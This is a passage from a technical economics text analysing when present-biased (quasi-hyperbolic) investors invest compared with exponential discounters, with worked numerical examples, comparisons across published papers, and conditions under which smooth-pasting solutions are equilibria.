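β̄/p_S = δβ1/p* + (1 − δ)β2/q*

so the present-biased trigger always lies between the triggers of the two exponential investors. In numbers, 2.5/p_S = 12.5 + 8.33, and p_S is 0.12. The same equation produces the lump-sum trigger if the exponential lump-sum triggers, 2 and 1.5, replace p* and q*: 2.5/X_S = 0.5 + 1, which gives 1.667.

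Present bias therefore moves the trigger in the same direction as a higher constant discount rate would. It lowers the trigger when the project pays a lump sum and raises it when the project pays an income over time. Grenadier and Wang's proof that p_S exceeds p* reduces to showing that q* > p*.

### Why the wish to forestall later selves loses

Present bias lowers the investment trigger because the current self wants to invest before a later self takes over, but it also raises the trigger because the current self values the project's future payments less.

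| Assumption | Income at which the investor builds |
| --- | --- |
| Exponential investor at 4% | 0.080 |
| Present-biased investor who can sell the project for its full value | 0.067 |
| Same, but the sale brings only two-thirds of that value | 0.100 |
| Present-biased investor who keeps the income | 0.120 |

The smaller payoff is enough by itself to make present bias delay investment instead of hastening it. The step from 0.100 to 0.120 occurs because the current self gives full weight to the cost if it invests now, but half weight to both the cost and the income if a later self invests. At an income of 0.10, investing now is worth 1.667 − 1 = 0.667 to the current self, while having a later self invest at the same income is worth 0.5 × (2.5 − 1) = 0.75, so the current self prefers to leave the investment to a later self.

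The current self is better off investing than letting its successor invest only if p/(ρ + λ − α) is greater than I, which in the running example requires an income above 0.12. Below that level, the current self has no reason to fear a handover, so it lacks the motive that leads the lump-sum investor to build early. The sophisticated trigger equals this threshold only because of the example's parameters. With other parameters, it can be higher or lower than the threshold.

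When income starts at 0.04, the present-biased developer who keeps the building has a 33% chance of ever building and a 5% chance of building within ten years. The exponential developer's chances are 50% and 19%. Grenadier and Wang expect portfolio developers to be more cautious than merchant builders and to contribute less to bursts of overbuilding.

### The naive investor waits longest

A naive investor expects later selves to use the exponential trigger, 0.080. If income is above that, the investor believes the next self will build as soon as it takes over.

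Suppose income is 0.11, so building now is worth 0.833 to both naive and sophisticated investors. A naive investor expects the next self to build immediately after a handover, which would make a handover now worth 0.875 to the current self. A sophisticated investor knows that the next self would wait until income reaches 0.12, which makes the handover worth 0.840. The naive investor therefore sees more value in waiting, and waits longer.

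Finding the naive trigger p_N takes more work than in the lump-sum case because it lies above p*. Below p*, the naive investor expects the next self to wait. Between p* and p_N, the investor expects the next self to build at once. The investor's value function obeys a different differential equation in each range, and Grenadier and Wang join the two solutions at p* by requiring equal values and equal slopes there. Value matching and smooth pasting at p_N supply the other two conditions. Kijima and Tian (2013), in *Investment and Capital Structure Decisions under Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, reduce this system to one equation, which, without tax, rearranges to

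p_N = q* × (ρ + (1 − δ)λ)/(ρ + λ) + δ[p* − q*ρ/(ρ + λ)] × (p*/p_N)^m

where −m is the negative root of the quadratic for the rate ρ + λ. In the running example m is 2, and the equation becomes p_N = 0.12 + 0.01 × (0.08/p_N)², which gives 0.124.

The naive investor procrastinates because each self expects the next one to build without delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin found that naive people put off tasks whose cost comes before the reward, as it does in a project that pays over time. Judged against the exponential plan, foresight therefore helps here, whereas it did harm in the lump-sum case.

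The next table varies only δ.

| δ | γ | Sophisticated trigger | Naive trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.087 | 0.087 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.120 | 0.124 |
| 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.141 | 0.146 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.180 | 0.180 |

The two present-biased investors behave the same way when δ = 1, because there is no present bias, and when δ = 0, because both then act like an exponential investor who discounts at 12%, as they do in the lump-sum case.

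Grenadier and Wang's own illustration uses a stronger bias and a more volatile income, with σ at 40%, ρ at 5%, δ at 0.3 and a new self arriving every three years on average. Their formulas give triggers of 0.165 for the exponential investor, 0.404 for the sophisticated one and 0.447 for the naive one. The two present-biased triggers are about 2.4 and 2.7 times the exponential trigger.

### A project that pays for a limited time

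Present bias hastens investment when the project pays a lump sum and delays it when the project pays a perpetual income. Grenadier and Wang note in a footnote that, at one intermediate payoff length, the sophisticated and exponential investors invest at the same time. The sophisticated investor invests earlier than the exponential investor if the income lasts for less time than that, and later if it lasts longer.

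They do not calculate this length, but it is about 8.05 years in the running example when income stops a fixed number of years after investment instead of continuing forever.

| Years of income | Exponential trigger | Sophisticated trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.04 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 8.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 25 | 0.127 | 0.158 |
| for ever | 0.080 | 0.120 |

If the project pays income for eight years, an exponential investor would choose the same trigger at a 12% discount rate as at 4%, so mixing the two rates doesn't change the trigger. Income that lasts only one year is almost a lump sum, and the sophisticated investor's trigger is then 14% below the exponential one, close to the 17% gap for a true lump sum.

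### Entry into a competitive industry

So far a single investor has owned the opportunity, and nobody else's building has affected the rent. Grenadier and Wang also consider an industry of many small firms, each of which can build one unit that then produces for ever. The price of output is

p = θ × D(Q)

where Q is the number of units already built, D falls as Q rises, and θ is a demand shock that follows geometric Brownian motion. While nobody builds, p moves just as before. When p reaches the level at which firms enter, enough of them build to stop it from rising further. The entry trigger is therefore also a ceiling on the price.

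Leahy (1993), in *Investment in Competitive Equilibrium*, showed that a firm in competitive equilibrium can ignore all future entry by its rivals and still choose the correct trigger, which is the one a solitary firm would choose if it could not influence the price. This holds even though the ceiling removes the best outcomes, which ought to discourage entry. Baldursson and Karatzas (1997), in *Irreversible investment and industry equilibrium*, call such a firm "a strange economic construct", because it understands the wider economy and is wrong only about its own industry. They prove the result for much more general kinds of randomness than geometric Brownian motion, and show that competition leads to the same investment that a planner maximising the total benefit to society would choose.

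The running example shows why ignoring rivals does a firm no harm. To an exponential investor with no competitors, an income of 0.08 is worth 2, and investing means giving up a right to wait that is worth 1. With competitors, the ceiling at 0.08 cuts the value of the income from 2 to 1. The right to wait is now worth nothing, because any profit from it would already have drawn in another firm. A firm that ignores its rivals therefore overvalues both the project and the right to wait by 1, and the two errors cancel. The income under this ceiling is the same capped stream that was worth exactly the cost in Maoz's version of the bad news principle.

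For present-biased entrants, the errors no longer cancel. Suppose sophisticated firms entered only at 0.12, the solitary trigger. The ceiling on income would reduce its value from 2 to 1.083, a loss of 0.917, while the option to wait that competition removes is worth 1 to a solitary investor. Entry at 0.12 would leave a profit of 0.083, so firms enter sooner. In Grenadier and Wang's terms, the loss of the option to wait outweighs the ceiling on income.

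The equilibrium trigger is the price at which the capped income is worth just what it costs. A ceiling at the current price takes away a fraction 1/β of the income's value, which is a half at 4% and a third at 12%. The capped income is then worth 12.5p at the lower rate and 5.56p at the higher one. The present-biased firm's valuation is the average, 9.03p, which equals the cost of 1 at p = 0.111. Grenadier and Wang's formula for the competitive trigger p_C rearranges to

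1/p_C = δ/p* + (1 − δ)/q*

The solitary investor's equation has the weights δβ1 and (1 − δ)β2 in place of δ and 1 − δ. Since β2 is greater than β1, it puts relatively more weight on the impatient trigger q*. The competitive trigger must therefore lie between the exponential trigger and the solitary sophisticated one. In the running example, the exponential trigger is 0.080, the competitive trigger is 0.111 and the solitary sophisticated trigger is 0.120. Competition removes about a quarter of the delay, but an industry of present-biased owners still expands later than one of exponential owners.

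Grenadier and Wang do not solve the competitive case for naive firms. A naive owner might believe that rivals will also keep to their plans, or that rivals lack this self-control. The literature has no standard assumption here, and each belief would lead to a different, complicated equilibrium.

### Borrowing and project size

Kijima and Tian let the owner finance part of the project with perpetual debt. Interest payments reduce the owner's tax bill, which raises the project's value and so lowers the trigger. But the owner defaults if earnings fall far enough, which destroys part of the firm's value. The owner now chooses when to invest, how much interest to promise and when to default.

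In Kijima and Tian's main example, the project costs 200, earnings grow at 1% a year with a volatility of 25%, and the tax rate is 15%. The owner has the same δ and λ as in Grenadier and Wang's illustration. Without debt, the exponential owner invests when annual earnings reach 27.11 and the sophisticated owner when they reach 77.12. With debt, the triggers are 25.72 and 73.62. Kijima and Tian conclude that debt weakens the effect of present bias. Debt does narrow the gap between the triggers from 50.0 to 47.9, but the ratio of the sophisticated trigger to the exponential one rises slightly, from 2.84 to 2.86. Kijima and Tian find a threefold difference hard to believe and attribute it to the exponential rate used for comparison, which the next section examines.

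Debt also makes naivety more harmful. A naive owner promises more interest than a sophisticated one and so defaults sooner, when earnings fall to 29.99 instead of 25.35. If both owed the same interest, the sophisticated owner would default first, for the same reason that a sophisticated investor invests first. The naive owner therefore invests later and defaults earlier. Kijima and Tian link this to a report that 61.5% of new manufacturing companies went out of business within five years, but young firms also close for many reasons other than present bias.

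Tian (2016), in *Optimal capital structure and investment decisions under time-inconsistent preferences*, describes a trade-off in which borrowing reduces the distortion in the investment date but worsens the one in the default date. In that article, naive owners always borrow a larger share of the firm's value than exponential owners do, while sophisticated owners are more likely to borrow a smaller share.

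All these models fix the size of the project. In *Investment and financing choices by time-inconsistent managers*, Gan, Xia and Chen (2018) let a manager choose the size as well as the investment date, the debt and the point of default. They also let the manager divert some of the cash at the shareholders' expense. They find that a present-biased manager faces a trade-off between the timing of the investment and its scale, so the trigger alone no longer measures how far present bias distorts the decision.

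Present bias can also reduce how much a firm invests, even when timing is not at issue. Kang and Ye (2016), in *Firm Investment Decisions Under Hyperbolic Discounting*, find that a firm that discounts its dividends hyperbolically invests too little, whether the cause is short-sighted owners or conflicts of interest inside the firm. In their model, a dividend tax or an investment subsidy that costs the government nothing overall can correct this underinvestment and raise the present value of dividends in every period.

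In an extension where a firm decides how far to expand its capacity, Wei and Wei (2024, *Irreversible investment under weighted discounting*) find that decreasing impatience instead leads to earlier investment.

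## Which exponential discount rate is the fair comparison?

Published results on how present bias affects the timing of investment seem to contradict each other. Grenadier and Wang find that present bias hastens investment when the payoff is a lump sum and delays it when the project pays over time. But Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *Weighted discounting*, find that it delays investment in a project that pays a lump sum, and Wei and Wei find that it leads a firm to expand earlier when the new capacity pays over time.

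The present-biased investors in these models behave in the same way. The papers' conclusions differ because they compare these investors with different exponential investors. In the running example, the present-biased investor's discount rate is 8% at zero delay (the current rate) and falls towards 4% for the distant future (the long-run rate). Grenadier and Wang compare this investor with an exponential investor who discounts at the long-run rate. Ebert and colleagues, like Wei and Wei, use the current rate. The table gives the triggers for the running example, calculated from the published formulas.

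| Project | Exponential at 4% | Present-biased | Exponential at 8% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lump sum: project value at investment | 2.000 | 1.667 | 1.640 |
| Income: annual income at investment | 0.080 | 0.120 | 0.131 |

Compared with exponential discounting at 4%, present bias lowers the lump-sum trigger by 17% and raises the income trigger by 50%. Compared with exponential discounting at 8%, it raises the lump-sum trigger by less than 2% and lowers the income trigger by about 9%. The naive investor's triggers, 1.675 and 0.124, also lie between those of the two exponential investors.

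### Averages of exponential discounters

Grenadier and Wang's investor has a weighted discount function (an average of exponential ones) because the date of the next handover is random. At a delay of t years, the current self is still in charge with probability e^(−λt) and applies the factor e^(−ρt). Otherwise it applies δe^(−ρt). The average is

e^(−λt) × e^(−ρt) + (1 − e^(−λt)) × δe^(−ρt) = δe^(−ρt) + (1 − δ)e^(−(ρ+λ)t)

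which is h(t). At ten years in the running example, the chance that no handover has happened is 45%, so the average factor is 0.670 × (0.449 + 0.551 × 0.5) = 0.486. Handovers are independent of the project's value, so the investor values every investment rule the same way whether the calculation uses the random factor or its average.

The hyperbolic function 1/(1 + kt) is also a weighted discount function. Its rates range from zero upwards and average k, and higher rates have less weight. Wei (2016), in *Weighted Discounting, Time Inconsistent Stopping and Their Applications*, an Oxford thesis that sets out this theory with proofs, uses a theorem of Sergei Bernstein to identify the whole class. A discount function is weighted if it is smooth and its successive derivatives alternate in sign (it falls, the fall slows, and so on). Nearly all the discount functions that economists use meet this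 condition.

Weights can also describe a group. The present-biased investor in the running example discounts like a committee of two members with equal votes, one who favours 4% and one who favours 12%. Wei cites a survey by the economist Martin Weitzman in which more than 2,000 economists gave widely different opinions about the right rate. Wei ranks groups by diversity using stochastic dominance, a standard way of comparing distributions. A group counts as more diverse if its members' rates are more widely spread or simply lower. Wei proves that one group is more diverse than another exactly when it discounts less heavily at every delay.

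In one of Wei's examples, a project's value grows at 1% a year with a volatility of 20%. A single decision-maker who discounts at 5.25% would invest when the project is worth 2.12 times its cost. A pair who favour rates of 3% and 7.5%, which average 5.25%, would wait until it is worth 2.17 times its cost.

The discount rate of a weighted function at zero delay is the average of its members' rates. In the running example this is

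ρ + (1 − δ)λ = 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 8%

As the delay grows, the impatient member gets less weight and the rate falls. Wei proves that the rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the members' rates, computed with the weights at that delay. At zero delay the variance is 0.04² = 0.0016, so the rate falls from 8% to 7.84% over the first year.

### The same triggers in different papers

For a lump-sum payoff under any weighted discount function, Wei obtains the trigger

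A/(A − 1) × I

where A is the average of β(r), and β(r) is the benchmark's β1 calculated at the rate r. With two rates, A is Grenadier and Wang's β̄, so the trigger is theirs too, as Wei points out.

The match is less obvious for Wei and Wei's model of capacity. A firm can add output at any time for K per unit. The price of q units is Xq^(−1/γ), where X is a demand shock with no drift and γ, which is above 1, is the elasticity of demand. An extra unit lowers the price of all the others, so it brings in only (1 − 1/γ) times the price. The firm adds the unit when this extra revenue reaches a fixed multiple of K. In the running example the multiple is 0.120, the same as the income trigger, because each extra unit is a small income project and the firm faces Grenadier and Wang's problem again for every unit. If γ is 1.5, extra revenue is a third of the price, so the price must reach 0.36 times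 K.

### Why the present-biased trigger lies in between

With no drift, the equation for β has the solution

β(r) = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

β(r) is concave because r enters through a square root, so the average of β at two rates is less than β at the average rate. In the running example, β is 2 at 4% and 3 at 12%, which average to 2.5, while β at 8% is 2.562. The lump-sum trigger β/(β − 1) falls as β rises, so the present-biased trigger, which uses the average β, is above the trigger at 8% and below the trigger at 4%. The same argument works with drift, as long as the drift is below every rate in the average.

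For an income project with no drift, the exponential trigger simplifies to ½σ²β²I. Grenadier and Wang's formula for the present-biased trigger becomes

p_S = ½σ² × (average of β) / (average of 1/β) × I

or 0.02 × 2.5/0.4167 = 0.120. If both members used 8%, the average of β would be 2.562 instead of 2.5 and the average of 1/β would be 0.390 instead of 0.417. Both changes raise the trigger, to 0.131. If both used 4%, both averages would move the other way and the trigger would fall to 0.080. Wei and Wei prove the same ordering for stochastic quasi-hyperbolic discounting in general: the equilibrium trigger lies between those of exponential investors who use the long-run rate and the current rate. (Their appendix prints two inequalities the wrong way round, but the result is correct.) The ordering applies only if the formula's trigger is an equilibrium, as it is in the running example.

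Another formula in Wei's thesis helps to explain why the present-biased triggers are so close to those at 8%. Without drift, the average of β equals

1 + 1/(σ√(2π)) × ∫ t^(−3/2) e^(−σ²t/8) (1 − h(t)) dt

where the integral runs over all delays t. The factor t^(−3/2) gives much more weight to short delays than to long ones, and at short delays the present-biased investor's rate is close to 8%. The formula also shows that any rise in h(t), at any delay, lowers the average of β and so raises the lump-sum trigger.

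This last result did not have to hold, because more disagreement among the members, or among an investor's selves, also makes the plan harder to keep, and Wei notes that this might have led to earlier investment. Both effects appear in the running example. Starting from X = 1, the exponential investor at 8% would wait for 1.640. A present-biased investor who could commit to one trigger would choose 1.73, because h discounts the distant future less heavily than an 8% investor does. Without commitment, the trigger drops to 1.667, still above 1.640, so the lighter discounting has the larger effect.

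### When patience means waiting longer

Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, give a general definition of patience that does not require a single rate. One person is more patient than another if the ratio of the first person's discount function to the second's never falls as the delay grows. For smooth discount functions, this means the more patient person's discount rate is no higher at any delay. The definition also implies that whenever the less patient person would wait for a larger, later payment, the more patient one would too.

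The present-biased investor is more patient than the 8% investor and less patient than the 4% investor. The ratio of h(t) to e^(−0.08t) is 1 at zero delay, 1.08 at ten years and 1.54 at 25 years, and keeps rising. The ratio of e^(−0.04t) to h(t) also rises throughout, towards 2. The table at the start of this section therefore orders the investors from most patient (left) to least patient (right).

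Quah and Strulovici prove that, for people with consistent plans, a more patient person stops later and values the opportunity more, whatever random process the payoffs follow. (They write "earlier" at one point in their introduction, about time-inconsistent people, but this is a slip, since they prove "later".) The proof starts with the less patient person's best plan. At every date before that person stops, the rest of the plan must be worth at least zero to them, or they would stop at once. A more patient person gives relatively more weight to the later parts of the plan, so the rest of it is also worth at least zero to them, and they continue too.

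The theorem requires that the person be free to stop at any time and that the payoff from stopping never be negative. The lump-sum project satisfies both conditions. Although X − I is negative when the project is worth less than it costs, no investor would invest then, so treating the payoff as zero in those cases changes nothing.

The income project fails the condition on the sum received. An owner who builds at date τ collects the income from τ onwards and pays the cost I at τ. The payoff equals all the income from today for ever, which no decision can change, minus the income lost before τ and minus I at τ. In this form, the sum received on stopping is −I, so building is like a chore. Quah and Strulovici use a chore to explain why they need the condition. If a chore gets worse with time, an impatient person may leave it until the last minute, while a patient one does it straight away.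 Similarly, the most patient investor in the table builds at the lowest income.

More patience can also mean stopping earlier for other reasons:

- The person can influence the payoffs. In one of Quah and Strulovici's examples, a person can pay a small cost to get through an unrewarding stage faster and reach a profitable one. Only a patient person thinks this worthwhile, and so reaches the end of the project sooner.
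- The discount rate varies with the payoffs. In another example, a project pays −1 now and −2 a period later, then either 21 or −4 with equal odds. Someone who halves the value of money each period values it at 0.125 and invests. A second person is the same except that, in the bad outcome, money in the final period keeps half its value instead of a quarter. The second person is more patient but gives the extra weight only to the loss, values the project at −0.375, and declines it.
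- The person's later selves disagree with the present one. Suppose a project pays 1, then −10, then a long series of small sums adding up to slightly more than 10. Someone who always halves the value of money each period takes the 1 and stops. Another person discounts in the same way today but will have perfectly patient later selves. They would accept the −10 for the sake of the small sums, and to prevent this the present self stops before collecting the 1.

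In the last example the later selves are more patient than the present self would like, which is the opposite of present bias. Quah and Strulovici show that the usual result holds for sophisticated people with decreasing patience, meaning that each later self is less patient about a given pair of dates than earlier selves. Hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters fit this description. The theorem is for discrete dates and projects that pay nothing on stopping, so it does not strictly cover the running example, but Wei's results for the lump-sum trigger suggest the same conclusion.

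### Is the difference about risk?

Wei and Wei try to reconcile their result with that of Ebert and colleagues by looking at risk. An investor who waits longer for a lump sum gives up a certain profit for an uncertain future one, and a firm that expands earlier pays a fixed cost for an uncertain income. They argue that decreasing impatience leads to more risk-taking in both cases. They use Drazen Prelec's measure of decreasing impatience, which is the percentage rate at which the discount rate is falling. In the running example it starts at 0.0016/0.08, or 2% a year. The formula is the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, a standard measure of risk aversion, applied to ln h(t) as if this were the utility of a delay of t years. Because ln h(t) curves in the opposite direction to a cautious person's utility of money, Wei and Wei interpret a higher value as a greater taste for risk.

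The comparison with the 8% investor fits this account. The present-biased investor takes more risk in both projects, holding out for 1.667 instead of 1.640 and accepting an income of 0.120 instead of 0.131. But the present-biased investor takes less risk than the 4% investor, settling for 1.667 instead of 2 and requiring an income of 0.120 instead of 0.080. This doesn't fit the account, because Prelec's measure is zero for every exponential investor, so the present-biased investor should take more risk than the 4% investor too.

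The two exponential investors are a further problem because they have the same score on Prelec's measure, yet the 4% investor takes much more risk in both projects than the 8% investor. A lower discount rate is enough to produce the whole pattern. Wei and Wei's account is correct for two investors with the same current rate, as their theorem assumes, but in that case the investor whose impatience decreases faster also discounts less at every delay. Describing the results in terms of risk-taking is helpful, but lower discounting causes them.

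The abstract of *Weighted discounting* treats delayed investment and more risk-taking as equivalent. They are equivalent for the lump-sum project, but for an income project the investor who takes more risk invests earlier.

### The case for the current rate

Wei and Wei argue that a fair comparison should change one thing at a time. Following Prelec, they divide a person's impatience into the current discount rate and how fast that rate falls. If present bias means a falling rate, the right benchmark is an investor whose rate starts at the same level and stays constant. The 4% rate in the running example is what remains after the whole fall, and they call such a rate "fully distorted by decreasing impatience".

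They add that none of the three parameters of stochastic quasi-hyperbolic discounting controls either part alone. Raising λ from 0.08 to 0.5 makes the rate fall faster, but it also raises the current rate from 8% to 29%. The earlier tables that varied λ or δ therefore mixed two effects, and most of the change came from greater overall impatience.

A more general hyperbolic function, 1/(1 + at)^(k/a), has separate parameters for the current rate, k, and for how fast the rate falls, a. Wei shows that, with k fixed, a higher a raises the lump-sum trigger. With k = 8% in the running example, the trigger is 1.640 when a is close to zero and 1.73 when a = 0.08, which gives the ordinary hyperbolic function. Wei and Wei show that a higher a lowers the trigger for capacity. Their version also multiplies the function by an exponential factor, because under 1/(1 + kt) alone an income that never ends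 would have an infinite present value.

The long-run rate is also awkward to use with the hyperbolic function, whose discount rate falls to zero. An exponential investor with a zero discount rate and a project with no drift would wait forever, because delay would not reduce the present value of the payoff. Any hyperbolic investor who ever invests is early by that standard.

The current rate is also the natural comparison for a committee. If the members favour 4% and 12%, few people would compare the committee with a single decision-maker who discounts at 4%, as its most patient member does.

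### The case for the long-run rate

In Grenadier and Wang's model, an investor without present bias would discount at the long-run rate. A reader who wants to know how much present bias hurts the investor, or how much removing it would help, should therefore compare the investor with an exponential one who discounts at the long-run rate of 4%. Every self also discounts at nearly 4% when choosing between two distant dates, so the selves come closest to agreeing on that rate.

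The current rate can also be extreme. The table recalculates the comparison for three published examples. The current rates and the triggers in the last column come from the formulas above. For Kijima and Tian, the table uses the version without debt, and the formulas are extended to include drift and tax.

| Example | Long-run rate | Current rate | Exponential trigger at long-run rate | Present-biased trigger | Exponential trigger at current rate |
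| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grenadier and Wang, lump sum | 5% | 55% | 2.88 | 1.75 | 1.39 |
| Grenadier and Wang, income | 5% | 28% | 0.165 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Kijima and Tian, income | 6% | 29% | 27.1 | 77.1 | 93.5 |

The almost threefold gap that Kijima and Tian doubted disappears when the exponential owner discounts at 29% a year. The present-biased owner then invests at earnings 18% below the exponential owner's trigger. But an exponential owner who discounts at 29% for ever, or at 55%, is not believable either, because those rates describe how the investor treats the next few months, and the comparison applies them to income decades away.

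The difficulty is greatest when each self is in charge for only an instant. The current rate is then infinite, and an exponential investor with an infinite rate would take a lump-sum project as soon as it covered its cost, as would the sophisticated investor. By the current-rate standard, present bias would have no effect, even though the sophisticated investor gives up a right worth 0.25 to a 4% investor when X = 1.

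The same choice arises outside the investment literature. *Equilibria for Time-inconsistent Regular-singular Control Problems with Non-exponential Discount* (2026) is about a firm that chooses how much effort to make and when to pay dividends. Its time-consistent benchmark is the case λ = 0, as in Grenadier and Wang's model, but in this paper a higher λ means less discounting. The benchmark is therefore the impatient investor instead of the patient one, and the firm's thresholds for effort and dividends rise with λ. Comparing results across papers requires checking which of the two investors each paper uses as its benchmark.

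### No single rate reproduces the investor

One can find the exponential rate at which an investor would behave like the present-biased one, rather than choosing a rate in advance. In the running example, that rate depends on the project. A rate of 7.5% matches the lump-sum trigger, as before, but 7.1% matches the income trigger.

The two rates are close, which makes present bias hard to detect from investment decisions. Suppose an observer knew the project's volatility, saw the investor take lump-sum projects at 1.667, and concluded that the investor discounts at a constant 7.5%. The observer would expect the investor to start an income project at 0.125 a year, but the investor would actually start at 0.120, which is only 4% lower.

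## When do the benchmark's solution methods fail?

Smooth pasting, which gave the exponential investor's trigger, also gave the present-biased investor's income trigger of 0.120. The method always works for an exponential investor, but for a present-biased investor it sometimes produces a trigger that the investor's later selves would not follow. Tan and colleagues found the condition under which they would follow it, and the running example meets that condition. If a new self took over every three years instead of every 12.5, the example would not meet it, and no trigger would be an equilibrium.

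### The income project as a cost problem

Tan and colleagues study a person who pays a running cost of X a year until they pay a fixed sum K to end it. A firm that rents a machine at a fluctuating price until it buys one is in this position. The income investor's problem is the same one rewritten:

E[∫ from τ to ∞ of h(s)p_s ds − h(τ)I]
= E[∫ from 0 to ∞ of h(s)p_s ds] − E[∫ from 0 to τ of h(s)p_s ds + h(τ)I]

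The first term on the second line does not depend on the investment date τ. Maximising the value of the project therefore means minimising the last term, which is the cost problem with X = p and K = I. The running cost is the income that the investor gives up by waiting. Every self can rewrite its problem in this way, so the two games have the same equilibria.

For a project with no drift, smooth pasting gives the candidate trigger

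p_S = (average of β) / (average of (β − 1)/r) × I

The averages run over the discount rates r that make up the investor's discount function, and β is the benchmark's β1 calculated at each rate. In the running example this is 2.5/20.83, or 0.120, as before. Tan and colleagues prove that the candidate is an equilibrium if and only if

average of β ≥ (average of r) × (average of (β − 1)/r)

Dividing both sides by the last average and multiplying by I turns this into

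p_S ≥ (average of r) × I

The average of r is the investor's current discount rate, which is 8% in the running example. So the income at the trigger must at least cover a year's interest on the cost at that rate. The candidate trigger of 0.120 exceeds 0.080, so it meets this condition.

### Why no other rule works

If λ rises from 0.08 to 0.36, a new self takes over every 2.8 years on average, the impatient rate becomes 40%, and β2 becomes 5. The candidate trigger is then 3.5/17.5 × 1 = 0.200. It fails because the current rate is 22%, so the trigger would have to be at least 0.220.

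The proof that nothing else works puts two limits on the lowest income at which any self invests.

That income cannot be below 0.220. A self who delays the investment for a moment loses income at the rate p and saves interest on the cost at 22% a year, so the saving is larger if p is below 0.220. After that moment, the rule cannot leave the later selves worse off than investing would, because otherwise they would invest. So a self who is supposed to invest at an income below 0.220 would rather wait a little.

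The trigger cannot be above 0.200 either. Every self must be willing to wait at incomes below the trigger, so waiting must be worth at least as much as investing there. The two values are equal at the trigger, so the value of waiting cannot rise more steeply with income than the value of investing at that point. But it does rise more steeply at any trigger above the smooth-pasting candidate. For example, if later selves invest at 0.220, a self that sees an income of 0.200 gets 1.750 by investing and 1.720 by waiting, so it invests.

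No income is both at least 0.220 and at most 0.200, so no trigger works. The same argument applies to more complicated rules, because any rule that allows investment has a lowest income at which it does so. Never investing fails too, because a self who sees a high enough income would invest.

The algebra reflects a familiar kind of procrastination. At an income of 0.200, each self would like the investment to happen soon, but not now. A short delay is attractive because each self discounts the next few months at a rate of about 22%. A long delay is unattractive because the income, discounted at 4%, is worth five times the cost of investing. If the present self expects later selves to invest soon, it leaves the investment to them. If it expects them to hold out for a higher income, it would rather invest immediately.

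Smooth pasting misses this because it only compares slopes. A curve can touch a line from above or from below, and the slopes match in both cases. Let G be the value of waiting minus the value of investing. Averaging the differential equations for the different rates gives the curvature of G at the candidate trigger:

½σ²p_S² × G″ = p_S − (average of r) × I

Just below the trigger, G has the same sign as the right side, and selves there are willing to wait if it is positive. At λ = 0.36 the right side is −0.020, and at every income between about 0.155 and 0.200, investing immediately is worth more than waiting for income to reach 0.200. The difference is small. At an income of 0.170, investing is worth 1.338 and waiting is worth 1.334. But in an equilibrium no self can gain at all by departing from the rule, so waiting for 0.200 is not an equilibrium.

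The next table varies λ alone.

| λ | Average time a self is in charge | Candidate trigger | Current rate × cost | Equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.08 | 12.5 years | 0.120 | 0.080 | yes |
| 0.20 | 5 years | 0.160 | 0.140 | yes |
| 0.285 | 3.5 years | 0.183 | 0.183 | borderline |
| 0.36 | 2.8 years | 0.200 | 0.220 | no |
| 0.56 | 1.8 years | 0.240 | 0.320 | no |

The current rate grows in proportion to λ, while the candidate grows only with the square root of λ, so a large enough λ always violates the condition. Even with a milder bias of δ = 0.9, the equilibrium disappears once selves last less than about 1.5 years on average. In many descriptions of present bias, the present lasts days or months, which falls within this range.

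### Why the exponential and lump-sum cases are safe

An exponential investor has only one discount rate, so the condition is p* ≥ ρI. This condition always holds because the income trigger p* equals (ρ + ½σ²β1) × I and the volatility premium, ½σ²β1, is positive.

The benchmark's solution methods work for the lump-sum project under any mixture of discount rates. In the two-rate case, the value of waiting is the payoff X_S − I times a weighted average of two powers of X/X_S, with exponents β1 and β2. Both powers are convex and the payoff is positive, so the value of waiting is also convex and lies above any line tangent to it, including the payoff line. Above the trigger, waiting only delays a profit that the investor could take now.

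The income project has no such guarantee because its two terms have different payoffs. The impatient term is multiplied by p_S/(ρ + λ) − I, which is negative if the project loses money at the impatient rate. At λ = 0.36 this payoff is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the impatient term bends downwards. A negative payoff does not always break the equilibrium. At λ = 0.20 the payoff is −0.33, but the patient term's upward bend still outweighs the impatient term's downward bend. In the running example the payoff is zero.

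### How much of the literature this affects

Grenadier and Wang restrict the parameters of their income project in a footnote, so they did not claim that their formula always works. Tan and colleagues add that outside the range this allows, there is no equilibrium to replace the formula. They describe the earlier successes of smooth pasting in such problems as more an exception than a rule.

The published illustrations pass the test. In Grenadier and Wang's, the trigger is 0.404, which exceeds the current rate times the cost, 0.281. With the same volatility, δ and ρ, their example would fail if new selves arrived more often than about every 14 months. Kijima and Tian's example without debt passes by a proportionally smaller margin. After-tax earnings at the sophisticated trigger are 65.6, and the test requires at least about 58.

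The problem also appears when a firm adds capacity in small steps. Wei and Wei derive the same inequality for that case, because each extra unit is a small income project. In their example, volatility is 20%, the long-run rate is 5% and δ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1 the trigger is 0.142 per unit of cost and the current rate is 10%, so the inequality holds. At λ = 1 the trigger is 0.335 and the current rate is 55%, so it fails, and the smooth-pasting solution implies that a firm could wait even when an extra unit was worth more than it cost.

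Wei and Wei trace the failure to decreasing impatience. If two discount functions start at the same rate, the trigger has to reach the same income under both. But the function whose rate falls faster makes the investor more patient about the future, which lowers the candidate trigger. Wei and Wei prove that if this function passes the test, so does the other one. At a starting rate of 22%, for example, the trigger has to reach 0.220. An investor whose rate stays constant would invest at 0.297, which passes. The rate of the two-rate investor at λ = 0.36 falls so quickly that the candidate drops to 0.200, which fails.

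For the generalised hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + at)^(k/a), Tan and colleagues show that smooth pasting works if a is less than k and k, the current discount rate, is no more than σ²/2. At a volatility of 20%, that limit is 2% a year. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smooth pasting may also work for investors with higher rates, but each case needs checking.

Smooth pasting remains useful because Tan and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists if its candidate fails, and that the candidate is an equilibrium if it passes. There may be other equilibria that smooth pasting does not find.

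### Two tests for an equilibrium

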